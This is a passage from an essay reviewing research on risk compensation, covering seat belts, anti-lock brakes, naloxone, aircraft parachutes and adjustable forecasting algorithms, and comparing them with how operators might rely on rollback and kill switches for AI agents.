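The top row alone would suggest that belts make people drive recklessly, and Cohen and Einav think some earlier papers made the mistake of relying on this kind of result. They also looked at pedestrians alone and at accident counts from 17 states and found no significant effect in either.

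This is good evidence against a full offset, but it doesn't rule out a partial one as firmly as the headline suggests. The margin of error around the bottom right figure, for people outside cars, runs from a fall of about 0.28% to a rise of about 0.20%. According to the laboratory studies that Cohen and Einav cite, belts prevent 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat occupants in accidents. With half of all occupants belted, a 1% rise in use should cut occupant deaths by about 0.3% if nobody drives differently. The measured fall was less than half of that. The difference could be explained if driving became about 0.16% more dangerous for each 1% rise in belt use, which would still be within the margin of error for people outside cars.

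Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. Offsetting may not be the only explanation for the gap. Observers generally counted belts at intersections, in daylight and midweek, so their counts are poor evidence of who wears a belt at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

One of Cohen and Einav's results points the other way. In one version of their model, deaths outside cars were about 8% higher in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a seat belt. The effect disappears in another version, and they did not explain it.

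Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved to this stricter enforcement. Strict laws were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths, and the 8% effect on deaths outside cars was no longer statistically significant in the longer data. But when they gave populous states more weight, moving from weak to strict enforcement was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis, as risk compensation would predict.

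They also followed the states over time. If drivers had gradually adapted to belts by taking more risks, the benefit should have shrunk. Instead, occupant deaths were about 5% lower in the year a strict law took effect and about 9% lower after four years or more. Rising belt use could have masked some decline in the benefit, although Cohen and Einav found that the laws raised use at once, with no significant change afterwards.

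### What crash tests and police reports leave out

Maheshri and Winston think most research on car safety cannot detect offsetting at all. In their model, a driver chooses a speed at each moment by weighing the benefit of getting further along the road against two risks. The first is the chance of each kind of accident, multiplied by the harm it would do. The second is the risk of losing the value of the rest of the journey. A device that makes accidents less harmful therefore makes a higher speed more attractive. Drivers also decide beforehand which car to take, which road to use, and whether to go out in a snowstorm.

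Crash tests suggested that seat belts cut the risk of death in a given collision by 45%. That figure does not account for the driver's choices, which play no part in a crash test.

Police reports cover real drivers, but only those who crashed. Suppose unbelted drivers have 100 crashes, which kill ten people. If belts halve the risk of death in each crash but drivers who wear them crash twice as often, there will be 200 crashes and still ten deaths. A researcher relying on police reports would see deaths per crash fall by half and conclude that belts work well. In the terms used for stop controls, the reports measure s but not R.

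Maheshri and Winston also doubt studies that use in-car cameras, because people drive differently when watched and the most reckless drivers are unlikely to volunteer. They put more trust in state-level comparisons like the seat-belt studies, but those work only where a law happens to create groups to compare.

They also dismiss the defence that crash tests are still useful for engineering. That seems too harsh, since calculating an offset requires knowing what the device would do if behaviour stayed the same, and a crash test is a reasonable way to find out. The mistake is to treat the test result as a forecast of lives saved.

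### Risk homeostasis and whether anyone can test it

If Wilde was right that drivers always return to a fixed target level of risk, there is little point in estimating offsets one device at a time. Lasting improvement would require changing the target, for example by rewarding people for accident-free years.

The death rate per mile driven fell by about 3% a year, so the risk of driving a mile in 2010 was about a fifteenth of what it had been in 1920. This seems to refute the theory, but a defender can answer that people hold constant their risk per hour, or per year of life, and that they now drive much further and faster. That may be true, but defenders need to name the unit before anyone looks at the figures. If they can choose between miles, hours and years afterwards, some unit will often fit. The target level of risk raises the same problem. Nobody observes it directly, so when accidents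 fall permanently, a defender can always say that people have come to want less risk.

It is also hard to see how drivers could adjust their behavior to a risk this small. The US rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). For someone driving 10,000 miles a year, that is roughly one death in 9,000 years. A device that prevents a sixth of deaths would make it one in 11,000 years, a change no driver could notice from experience. Drivers may well respond to near misses, skids and a general feeling of safety, but then the theory is about felt risk, which need not match the actual risk of death.

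A testable version of Wilde's theory would say that occupants' risk of death per mile returns to its old level within a few years of a safety law. The seat-belt studies are strong evidence against that version, since the benefit had grown after four years. Looser versions are harder to refute, mainly because they predict less. Wilde's practical advice still holds up reasonably well, because people who gain by being careful may take more care whether or not they have a fixed target level of risk.

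### Anti-lock brakes

The best case for a large offset on ordinary roads comes from anti-lock brakes, which release and reapply many times a second so that the wheels do not lock and the driver can steer while braking hard. Drivers can feel the difference the first time they stop on a wet road, and they can use the extra control to drive faster or follow the car ahead more closely.

A trial in Munich in the 1980s compared taxis from one fleet with and without anti-lock brakes. The two groups had accidents at about the same rate. Observers rode along without knowing which brakes a taxi had, and they noted harder driving in the anti-lock group. Their observations matter because equal accident rates alone could mean that the brakes prevented few accidents in city traffic.

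Sagberg and colleagues observed taxis in Norway and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely. Econlib mentions the same tendency in later research on these brakes. Airbags did not have a comparable effect in the Norwegian study, which makes sense because an airbag doesn't change how a car handles. But the researchers had not assigned the brakes, so drivers who like to follow closely may have ended up in the taxis that had them. Unlike most drivers, taxi drivers can also earn more by arriving sooner.

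Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied individual drivers and concluded that riskier driving appeared to offset the technical safety benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. Their conclusion about airbags differs from that of Sagberg and colleagues. Part of the explanation may be that drivers choose their cars, and someone who plans to drive hard has more reason to buy the safer one. Correcting for such choices statistically is difficult, as two of the three economists argued twenty years later.

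American crash statistics eventually showed that cars with anti-lock brakes had somewhat fewer crashes overall than other cars, but about as many fatal ones, because an increase in cars running off the road cancelled the fall in other fatal collisions. Offsetting could explain this, but so could drivers who swerve in a panic and, because the wheels still steer, leave the road instead of sliding straight on. Crash statistics alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

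### Systems that step in by themselves

Electronic stability control uses much of the same hardware as antilock brakes and has a far better safety record. It brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide, and evaluations in several countries found large falls in the single-vehicle crashes it is meant to prevent. Most drivers rarely feel it work, so they have few chances to learn how much faster it would let them drive.

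Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. The largest evaluation comes from a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety agency, run by the non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that the technology reduced rear-end crashes by 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. For rear-end crashes that injure someone, MITRE reports reductions of up to 60%. The version that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 9%.

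These results come from police-reported crashes, so Maheshri and Winston's objection applies. If drivers with emergency braking look at their phones more and have more accidents of every kind, a comparison among crashed cars may not show the increase.

Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, avoid this by using data on all registered cars in Texas over nine years, including those that never crashed. They find that driver-assistance systems reduce the risk of having any accident by 11 to 14%. This figure already includes the effect of any changes in how people drove, so any riskier driving did not cancel out the benefit.

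The 52% figure covers one type of crash and the 11 to 14% figure covers all crashes, so the difference between them can't be treated as an offset. If a quarter of a car's accidents were rear-end crashes of the relevant type, halving those would cut the total by about 12% with no change in drivers' behaviour. The Texas study also covers a wider set of systems. Axios reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group that analyses insurers' records, also found significantly fewer claims for cars with such features in March 2026.

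National totals are still little help here, as in 1975. Maheshri and Winston point out that the US death rate stopped improving after 2010, just as these systems were spreading. The rate then fell in 2025, when deaths dropped by 6.7% to an estimated 36,640. Depending on whether they looked only at the years to 2023 or only at 2025, a reader might suspect a complete offset or none.

The contrast with anti-lock brakes fits one of safety researcher James Hedlund's conditions for compensation, that people must notice a measure before they respond to it. Emergency braking is also unpleasant, and few people would choose it as their normal way of stopping. But drivers constantly notice systems that steer and brake for miles at a time, and they may stop watching the road.

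### Racing drivers

One would expect offsetting to be strongest in racing, because drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, gain places by taking risks, know exactly what their cars can do, and have the skill to use any extra margin of safety. Econlib quotes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of a rule requiring drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. The rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, and accidents per race increased.

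The drivers did respond, but the extra accidents came nowhere near cancelling the restraint's benefit to them. If the restraint prevented 95% of serious injuries, accidents would have had to become twenty times as frequent to bring the injuries back, and races could hardly have finished. The extra accidents still wrecked cars and may have endangered people who don't wear the restraint. Whether the rule looks like a failure or a success therefore depends on whether wrecks or injuries are counted.

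Other things in racing may have changed at the same time, and a few dozen professionals on a closed track are very different from ordinary drivers. Still, even highly skilled drivers with strong incentives evidently do not always offset the full safety benefit of a device that is good enough.

### How the estimates compare

| Measure | Design | Estimated offset | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
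| US car standards of the 1960s | Peltzman projected earlier death rates forward | About 100% | The result changes with the model |
| The same standards | Crandall and Graham also used national time series | Partial, well below the engineering gains | Few observations and many influences |
| Seat-belt laws, 1983–1997 | Cohen and Einav compared states as laws arrived | None detected | Too imprecise to exclude a partial offset |
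| Seat-belt laws, 1983–2019 | Anderson and colleagues extended that comparison | Mostly none detected | Some offset appears when populous states get more weight |
| Early airbags and anti-lock brakes | Winston and colleagues studied individual drivers | Roughly complete | Drivers choose their own cars |
| Anti-lock brakes | Munich trial within one taxi fleet | Roughly complete for accidents | Few accidents may have been preventable |
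| Stability control | Crash statistics from several countries | Too small to cancel the gains | Nobody measured driving directly |
| Driver assistance, including emergency braking | Maheshri and colleagues used all cars registered in Texas | Not separated; accidents fell by 11 to 14% | The figure combines device and behaviour |
| NASCAR head-and-neck restraint | Pope and Tollison compared accidents and injuries | Small for injuries, despite more accidents | Racing differs greatly from road driving |

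Drivers offset part of the benefit of some safety measures, but a full offset is rare. In 2003, Cohen and Einav called the results from studies of deaths outside cars mixed. Winston and colleagues wrote in 2006 that most tests of car-safety policies had found some offsetting. Both can be right if the effect is usually modest and depends on the device. The claims of a full offset come from an unstable model, from drivers who chose their own cars, and from taxis with a device that may have had little safety benefit to offset.

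How much drivers offset a safety device seems to depend mostly on whether they can feel what it does and whether they gain something by taking more risk. Anti-lock brakes meet both conditions. Seat belts are easy to notice but do not make a car corner any better, and drivers don't notice stability control until something goes wrong. The device's effectiveness also matters, because one that prevents a lot of harm can still leave drivers safer overall even if they drive much less carefully.

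By this reasoning, a rewind function for an AI agent is more like anti-lock brakes than emergency braking. The operator knows it is there, can try it on a harmless task, and saves time by relying on it. An operator has much less opportunity to take advantage of a monitor that blocks one dangerous command a month. This is only an analogy, and it probably makes agents look safer than they are in one respect. Traffic, speed limits and fear of injury limit how much more danger drivers can create, whereas an operator can start ten times as many agents in an afternoon without being personally exposed to the danger.

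## Medicine, sport and aviation: rescue after something goes wrong

A kill switch does nothing until an agent has gone wrong and someone reacts, whereas a seat belt is already in place when a car crashes. Kill switches are therefore most like rescue devices, such as an antidote for a drug overdose or a parachute for an aircraft in trouble. Like rollback, these devices help only if somebody uses them in time, which makes disappointing results harder to interpret. If a rescue device saves fewer lives than its makers expected, people may have taken more risks, or they may not have used it.

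### Naloxone and the laws that widened access to it

Naloxone reverses an overdose of heroin, fentanyl or another opioid. People who have overdosed usually can't take it themselves, so a bystander has to give it. US prescription rules long kept friends and relatives from getting the drug, but by 2017 every state had passed a law that widened access.

States passed naloxone laws in different years. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing cities that already had a law with cities that did not yet have one, mostly with data from 2010 to 2015. They controlled for lasting differences between places, nationwide changes over time, separate state trends and other opioid laws. After a naloxone law took effect, arrests for possessing opioids rose by 17%, opioid-related emergency-room visits by 15% and opioid-related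 thefts by 30%. Opioid deaths did not change on average, but they rose by 14% in the Midwest.

If naloxone saves lives and deaths still don't fall, drug users may have offset the whole benefit by taking more risks. The two economists call this moral hazard, but risk compensation is the better term because users risk their own lives. They also acknowledge that deaths might not fall even if nobody becomes less careful, because people whom naloxone saves may go on using opioids and overdose again. They quote a police major in Dayton, Ohio, whose officers had revived one man twenty times. Their estimates combine this survival effect with any extra risk-taking and cannot separate the two. AI agents would pose the same problem. A firm that recovers from a deleted database stays in business and keeps delegating, so its later accidents wouldn't prove that it had become reckless.

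Critics objected at once. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), in *The moral hazard of quantitative social science*, saw little pattern in the plotted data once he ignored the fitted curves, and warned that trends over time could be a serious problem. He also distrusts arguments in which a side effect outweighs the main effect. His distrust is a good reason to want more evidence, but it doesn't refute the result, since a small change in behaviour can cancel the benefit of a weak safety device. *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?* (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2018) adds that the study's key variables were poor measures of drug use.

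The small amount of naloxone involved is another reason for doubt. If overdoses rose by 15% and deaths stayed level, naloxone must have saved about 13% of the people who would otherwise have died. Roughly two people per 100,000 died each quarter in the study's data, so that is about 0.3 lives per 100,000 a quarter. Research by Peet, Powell and Pacula, summarised in NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025), found that before 2016 a law letting pharmacists dispense naloxone directly led to only 1.4 extra pharmacy claims per 100,000 residents a quarter. About one in five of those would have had to save a life. Community groups also gave out naloxone, in some places on a large scale. Baltimore's programme went from 42 kits a month to 769 after Maryland's law took effect, but that was in October 2015, three months before the study's data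 end.

Doleac and Mukherjee kept their main findings in the journal version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), but wrote more cautiously of "no net measurable reduction" in deaths and called naloxone's role in harm reduction clear and important. The economist Sergey Alexeev tried to reproduce the work in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* (2026). He reports that the origin of its Google search data cannot be verified, that some of the law dates are wrong and that the statistical inference is invalid. After correcting these problems, he found no increase in emergency admissions. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* adds that the hospital data had gaps for fifteen states and that the theft records Alexeev obtained showed almost no opioid-related thefts in 2015. Filter favours harm reduction, but other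 researchers can check these specific faults.

Alexeev's own result covers only hospital admissions. Doleac and Mukherjee noted that a user whom a friend revives at home may never go to hospital. Admissions could therefore stay level while drug use became riskier. Even so, the rise in emergency visits, one of the main pieces of evidence for offsetting, no longer looks reliable.

### Naloxone's effect on deaths and on drug users

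Studies of deaths disagree too. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) found 9 to 10% fewer opioid deaths after naloxone laws, apparently because of states that acted before 2011. Peet, Powell and Pacula found no fall in deaths until 2016, when the first nasal spray let untrained bystanders give the drug without injecting it. In states that adopted a law after that, deaths from heroin and other non-synthetic opioids fell by 39%. Deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids did not fall, and one dose is typically too little to reverse such an overdose. If this is right, most of the laws in Doleac and Mukherjee's data saved few lives because naloxone was hard to give, so there was little benefit for riskier drug use to offset.

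*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* suggests the opposite. Deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine rose after states passed naloxone laws and rules to control prescribing, and the researchers suspect that the policies pushed people towards illicit drugs. But fentanyl was spreading through the illicit supply in the same years, so it is hard to attribute the rise to any one law.

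*When effects cannot be estimated* (Rudolph, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain the disagreement. Once every state had a naloxone law, there were no states without one to compare with the last to adopt. In 63% of states, the naloxone law also came within two years of a Good Samaritan law, which gives some legal protection to people who witness an overdose and seek help. Rudolph and colleagues therefore asked a narrower question: what would have happened if each state had acted a year later? They estimate about 1.5 more deaths per 100,000 people aged 12 and over in 2018, with a margin of error from slightly fewer deaths to 3.2 more. They present this as a demonstration of the method and warn against treating it as a causal effect.

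Two mass giveaways of naloxone in Pennsylvania had opposite results. Fatal overdoses fell sharply after the first and rose after the second. Dowd (2024), in *Essays on the Economics of Increasing Public Naloxone Availability*, attributes the difference to xylazine, a tranquilliser that had entered the drug supply and on which naloxone has no effect. That explains why the second giveaway did little good, but not why deaths rose. Death counts alone can't show whether the drug supply became deadlier or users trusted a rescue that no longer worked. The second explanation would make this a real case of an overrated control.

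Studies that follow drug users measure risk-taking more directly. Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues (2022), in *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, reviewed seven of them, with 2,578 participants. Five measured heroin use, and none found an overall increase after people received naloxone to take home. Drug Policy Facts' *Take-Home Naloxone Does Not Lead To Riskier Drug Use* quotes another study, of people who inject drugs, which found no change after naloxone training in how often they injected or the share of time they used drugs alone. Using alone is particularly important because naloxone can't help someone who overdoses with nobody there to give it.

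Elliott, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Higher levels of naloxone protection are associated with lower risk-taking*, followed 422 New Yorkers who used unprescribed opioids. Those who had both naloxone and someone to give it at least 75% of the time took fewer risks and overdosed less. This is weak evidence that the protection caused the difference, since cautious people are more likely to keep naloxone at hand and to have company. But if protected users were much more reckless, one would expect the opposite result. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* offers a reason why having naloxone might not lead people to take more risks: it can throw them into withdrawal, which they badly want to avoid.

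None of this gives a value for s. Fischer, Asher and colleagues (2025) found in *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* that 98.3% of people survived after somebody from a programme for drug users gave them naloxone. Some would have survived without it, and programmes that waited for participants to return typically heard from only about a tenth of them. The evidence makes a full offset unlikely wherever naloxone is easy to use and works on the drug taken. Studies that rely on drug users' self-reports could still miss a small partial offset.

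### Emergency contraception

Emergency contraceptive pills can prevent pregnancy if taken within a few days of unprotected sex. Doctors can supply them in advance so that women have them at home, and critics feared this would make people careless about regular contraception. Researchers could randomise who got the pills in advance, so their trials are better evidence than any comparison of state laws.

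*U.S. Selected Practice Recommendations for Contraceptive Use, 2024*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, draws on 17 studies of giving women emergency contraceptive pills in advance. Women with pills at home used them two to seven times as much as other women. Most studies found no difference in regular contraceptive use or in sexually transmitted infections. Yet pregnancies barely fell. In four randomised trials, the pregnancy rate over a year among women given pills in advance was 0.9 times that of other women, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 1.2.

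A 2005 trial by Raine and colleagues, with 2,117 young women in the San Francisco area, suggests that keeping emergency contraceptive pills at home prevented few pregnancies because women often didn't take them, not because they became more careless. Over six months, about 40% of women had unprotected sex, whether or not they had pills at home. Those with pills at home were more likely to take them (37% against 21%), but fewer than half of all participants who had unprotected sex took any. The pregnancy figures alone could be mistaken for evidence that careless behaviour had cancelled the benefit.

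There was some sign of substitution in another American trial, where women with easier access to the pills were more likely to say they had at some point taken them because they did not want to use condoms or another method. The effect was too small to show up clearly in the number of pregnancies. The pills do not protect against infection, so a woman who relied on them would still have had a reason to use condoms.

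A stop control could fail in the same way. If a firm installs one and its losses stay the same, the operators may have become bolder in what they delegate, or they may never have used the control. The firm would need records of both the delegated work and the stops to tell which happened.

### Avalanche airbags

An avalanche airbag is a rucksack with one or two large balloons. A skier caught in a slide pulls a handle to inflate them, which makes burial less likely. *What Is New in Altitude- and Cold-Related Illnesses of Travel*, a summary of medical guidelines, reports that airbags reduce mortality by 11%. This probably refers to the 11 percentage points that Haegeli and colleagues calculated from accident records in 2014. They found that an inflated airbag halved mortality among people seriously caught in an avalanche, from 22% to 11%.

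In the records, one airbag in five did not inflate, most often because the skier failed to deploy it. Allowing for that, mortality fell only to 13%. This lowers s from 0.5 to about 0.41 and the break-even point from 2 to 1.7, so skiers with airbags would have to get caught in avalanches 70% more often to lose the benefit.

In a later online choice experiment, Haegeli and colleagues asked backcountry skiers to choose between descriptions of terrain, once with an airbag and once without. People who did not own an airbag tended to choose more aggressive terrain when the scenario gave them one. This is some of the clearest evidence of compensation for any rescue device, because the same person answered both ways. But the skiers made their choices on a screen, without cold, companions or danger, and the order of the questions may have hinted at the purpose. Surveys that compare owners with non-owners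 are harder to interpret because owners chose to have an airbag, just as drivers in some studies chose their own cars. Neither method shows that airbag users get caught 70% more often.

### Whole-aircraft parachutes

Cirrus makes small private aircraft with a parachute that can lower the whole plane to the ground. The pilot fires it by pulling a handle in the cabin ceiling. Despite the parachute, the aircraft did not have an excellent safety record at first. AVweb's *Aviation Consumer* describes an overall accident rate lower than the average for private flying, but a slightly higher fatal accident rate.

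That looks like offsetting, with pilots flying into weather they would otherwise have avoided. Another explanation is that pilots didn't pull the parachute handle. *How Cirrus radically reduced fatal accidents*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports Cirrus's statement that nobody has died when a pilot deployed the parachute within its normal limits. It also cites an estimate from the Cirrus owners' association that more than 125 people died in accidents where the parachute would probably have worked but nobody used it. Military pilots behaved similarly when ejection seats were new, because they did not trust the seats.

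*Cirrus Airframe Parachute System and Odds of a Fatal Accident* (2017) covers crashes from 2001 to 2016. Smithsonian Magazine reports that it counted 288 accidents and 57 parachute deployments, and that the odds of a fatality were 13 times lower when the parachute was deployed. This figure probably overstates the parachute's effect, because a pilot who loses control just above the ground has no time to pull the handle, and these accidents are counted among those without a deployment. In a 2016 accident near Colorado Springs, the pilot deployed the parachute, but the US National Transportation Safety Board listed the low altitude as a contributing factor.

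After a spike in fatal crashes, Cirrus rebuilt its pilot training and told pilots to treat the parachute as a primary response to an emergency. Flying's *Cirrus Rethinks Approach to Transition Training* reports that the fatal accident rate fell from nearly twice the industry average to half of it. AVweb's *What The Frederick Crash Reveals About Cirrus Accident Trends* describes a year with both a record number of parachute deployments and a record-low fatal accident rate of 0.32 per 100,000 hours. The training also included simulator sessions and practice in difficult conditions, so better flying may account for part of the improvement.

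The more often pilots use the parachute in time, the larger the increase in dangerous flying needed to cancel its benefit. Suppose that when a pilot pulls the handle in time, the parachute saves 90% of the people who would otherwise die. If pilots pull it in time in a fifth of potentially fatal emergencies, s is 0.18, and a 22% increase in dangerous flying cancels the benefit. If they do so in three fifths, s is 0.54, and dangerous flying would have to more than double to cancel it. The training may have encouraged some pilots to take more risk, but the fatal rate fell anyway.

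Passengers and people outside the aircraft had no say in any of this. The crash in AVweb's headline was a 2014 collision between a Cirrus and a helicopter in Maryland. The Cirrus came down under its parachute and both people aboard survived, but the three people in the helicopter died.

### Skydiving and deaths under good parachutes

The equipment designer Bill Booth proposed, half in jest, that as skydiving gear improves, skydivers take enough extra risks to keep the death rate the same. His proposal is a version of risk homeostasis.

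The automatic activation device, a small unit that opens the reserve parachute if the jumper is still falling fast near the ground, best tests this. It needs no decision from anyone, which matters because a jumper at 2,500 feet without an open parachute is about 13 seconds from impact, according to Parachutist's *Malfunction, Malfunction, Malfunction*. Jumpers have still died with the device switched off. *A Positive Direction*, the United States Parachute Association's review of 2021, reports no deaths for six years among jumpers who failed to open a parachute and none for seven years among those who opened one too low. It credits the devices and a shift to opening parachutes at higher altitudes.

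But as the devices spread in the 1990s, jumpers also took up smaller and faster parachutes, and more of them died in landing accidents. According to USPA's *How Safe is Skydiving?*, many accidents now happen when a jumper, often an experienced one who is pushing the limits, misjudges a landing under a parachute that works perfectly. This fits Booth's rule, but the automatic device probably isn't the cause. It doesn't make landing a smaller, faster parachute any safer, and better materials and the appeal of speed could explain the change without it.

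The trend in skydiving deaths again depends on whether they are counted per year or per jump. Scott (2019), in *Skydiving Fatalities Hit Historic Low*, reports 14 American deaths in about 126,000 jumps in 1961, or one in 9,000. USPA's *Striving for Zero* reports 15 deaths in about 3.3 million American jumps in 2019, or one in 220,000. The risk per jump fell by about 96%, although deaths per year hardly changed. The yearly count alone could suggest a fixed target.

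### Helmets, vaccines and HIV medication

Several preventive measures have raised similar worries, most of which the evidence did not support. Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets in 2019. Eighteen found no support for risk compensation, three had mixed results and two, from a single research group, supported it. In Norwegian experiments, regular helmet wearers rode more slowly without one, which seemed to show compensation. But cyclists who did not usually wear a helmet rode no faster when they put one on, and a later experiment found no increase in speed even after such riders had time to get used to it. The regular wearers may have slowed down just because they were uncomfortable riding without familiar equipment.

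Ski helmets have a similar record. *Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury* cites data from 1995 to 2012 in which the share of skiers wearing helmets rose from 8% to 84% and head injuries fell by 62%. Other changes may have helped, but skiers did not cancel the benefit by taking more risks.

Some people feared that teenagers vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, would have riskier sex. Kasting and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in 2016 and found no sign of this in sexual behaviour, pregnancies or infections.

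Pre-exposure medication for HIV, which people without HIV take to avoid infection, is the exception. Traeger and colleagues pooled 17 studies of gay and bisexual men in 2018, and most showed an increase in sex without condoms. Rectal chlamydia also rose, though frequent testing of people on the medication may account for some of that. In a British trial with 544 men, however, the medication cut HIV infections by 86%, and other sexually transmitted infections were about as common in both groups. At that level of protection, exposure to HIV would have to grow sevenfold to cancel the benefit. The medication does not protect against chlamydia, so it does nothing to offset any extra risk of that infection.

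Across all these cases, people differed in how far they noticed the protection, chose the risk and suffered the consequences.

| Device | Could the protected person see it? | Did they choose the risk? | Who bore the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naloxone | Yes with a kit at hand, but hardly from a change in the law | Partly, since addiction limits choice | Mostly the user |
| Emergency contraception | Yes | Usually, together with a partner | Mostly the woman |
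| Avalanche airbag | Yes | Yes | The skier, sometimes companions and rescuers |
| Aircraft parachute | Yes | The pilot did, passengers did not | Everyone aboard, occasionally outsiders |
| Automatic activation device | Yes, but it does nothing on a normal jump | Yes | Almost always the jumper |
| Bicycle helmet | Yes | Partly, since drivers add to it | The rider |
| HPV vaccine | Only at the injection | Usually, and often years later | The vaccinated person and partners |
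| HIV medication | Yes, with each dose | Usually | The user, and partners for other infections |

### What carries over to stopping an AI agent

The Cirrus record is probably the most useful guide to how people treat a kill switch. A pilot who fires the parachute gives up control of the aircraft and will probably damage it, so pilots are tempted to keep trying to fix the problem. An operator may hesitate for the same reason, because halting every agent in the company also halts all their useful work. People can lose most of the benefit of either device by using it too late, even if they take no extra risks.

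HIV medication suggests looking for offsetting in the harm that a device does not cover, which for rollback includes misdirected emails and payments.

These cases differ most from the use of AI agents in who gets hurt. In most of them the user risks death or injury, and that fear remains a strong reason for care even when a rescue device is available. An operator whose agent leaks customer records faces no such danger. Doleac and Mukherjee cite two studies of protection that left other people at risk. One found that car insurance, which spares drivers part of the cost of a crash, greatly increased traffic deaths. The other found that effective treatment more than doubled the number of sexual partners of people who already had HIV, though better health may explain much of that increase.

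Rescue is also unpleasant or expensive for many of these people. Naloxone can bring on withdrawal, and a parachute landing may wreck the aircraft. Few would choose to go through it, and most seldom do. A developer can rewind an agent several times a day with almost no trouble or expense, so operators may well offset more of the safety benefit by taking risks than skydivers or drug users do, although mistakes made on a copy of the files would do little harm.

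## Being able to take over: adjustable algorithms and driver assistance

An operator with a stop control has handed the work to a machine and kept only the power to step in, whereas drivers with seat belts and pilots with parachutes still do the work themselves. Psychologists have studied this kind of delegation with forecasting software, and road-safety researchers have studied it with cars that steer themselves while a driver supervises.

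Being able to step in could backfire in two ways. People might hand over more work because they can override the machine, which raises R, the growth in exposure. They might also watch the machine less closely, which lowers s, the share of harm the control prevents. The forecasting experiments are mostly about the first effect, and the driving studies are about the second.

### Forecasts that people may adjust

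People often refuse to use a statistical model once they know it makes mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could correct it. In Study 1, 288 people in a university lab estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Most of them could choose to base their estimates on a statistical model instead, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

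When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule the model on ten of the 20 students. A fourth group did not make this choice, because they saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. The other participants chose before seeing any forecasts, so they were responding to the permission itself rather than to experience of using it.

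Study 2 ran online with 816 people and varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they couldn't adjust them, 47% chose to use the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did, and these three shares did not differ significantly. Those who could move a forecast by up to 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.3 on average. People seem to have wanted some say in the result, even a very small one.

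The effect also occurs with forecasts made by people. In a supplementary study, some participants were offered another person's forecasts instead of a model's. The share who used them rose from 21% to 41% when participants could adjust them slightly, about as large an increase as for the model's forecasts.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a different task, predicting hourly bike rentals. Among the 180 participants who had to choose, 73.9% used a model they could adjust by up to 50 bikes, compared with 51.1% for a fixed one. Showing some people charts of how the model reached its predictions made almost no difference to whether they chose it (63.9% against 60.2%), although the charts may have been easy to ignore.

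Other attempts have produced less clear results. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, used two online platforms to repeat an earlier study and also let some people influence how the model was built. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing its inputs did not. Combining this kind of control with the power to adjust forecasts had no additional effect. A fuller version, Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reports that the results only partly confirm the earlier findings and raises reproducibility problems. The effect is probably real, but its size is much less certain. The gap was over 40 percentage points in the original laboratory study but a little over 20 in the larger online study and in the bike-rental replication.

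### Why the extra delegation was worth having

These people delegated more, but they did not over-delegate, because the model forecast better than they did. For the same reason, many people who refused the fixed model were delegating too little. In Study 3, 818 people made two rounds of forecasts and could choose their method in the second. Those who relied on their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model alone and 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles. Participants chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in skill, but in the earlier studies too, the groups allowed to adjust the model made more accurate forecasts and earned more.

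In the bike-rental study, average error also fell, from 128 bikes with a fixed model to 110 with limited adjustment and 100 when people could use the predictions freely.

Most of this gain came from using the model rather than from correcting it. In the first round of Study 3, the researchers assigned the method, so nobody could avoid the model. People who could adjust it freely did slightly worse than people who had to accept its forecasts, and limited adjustment brought no measurable benefit. The bike-rental results are slightly more favourable to human judgement. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions, so some people can evidently improve on a forecast they are shown.

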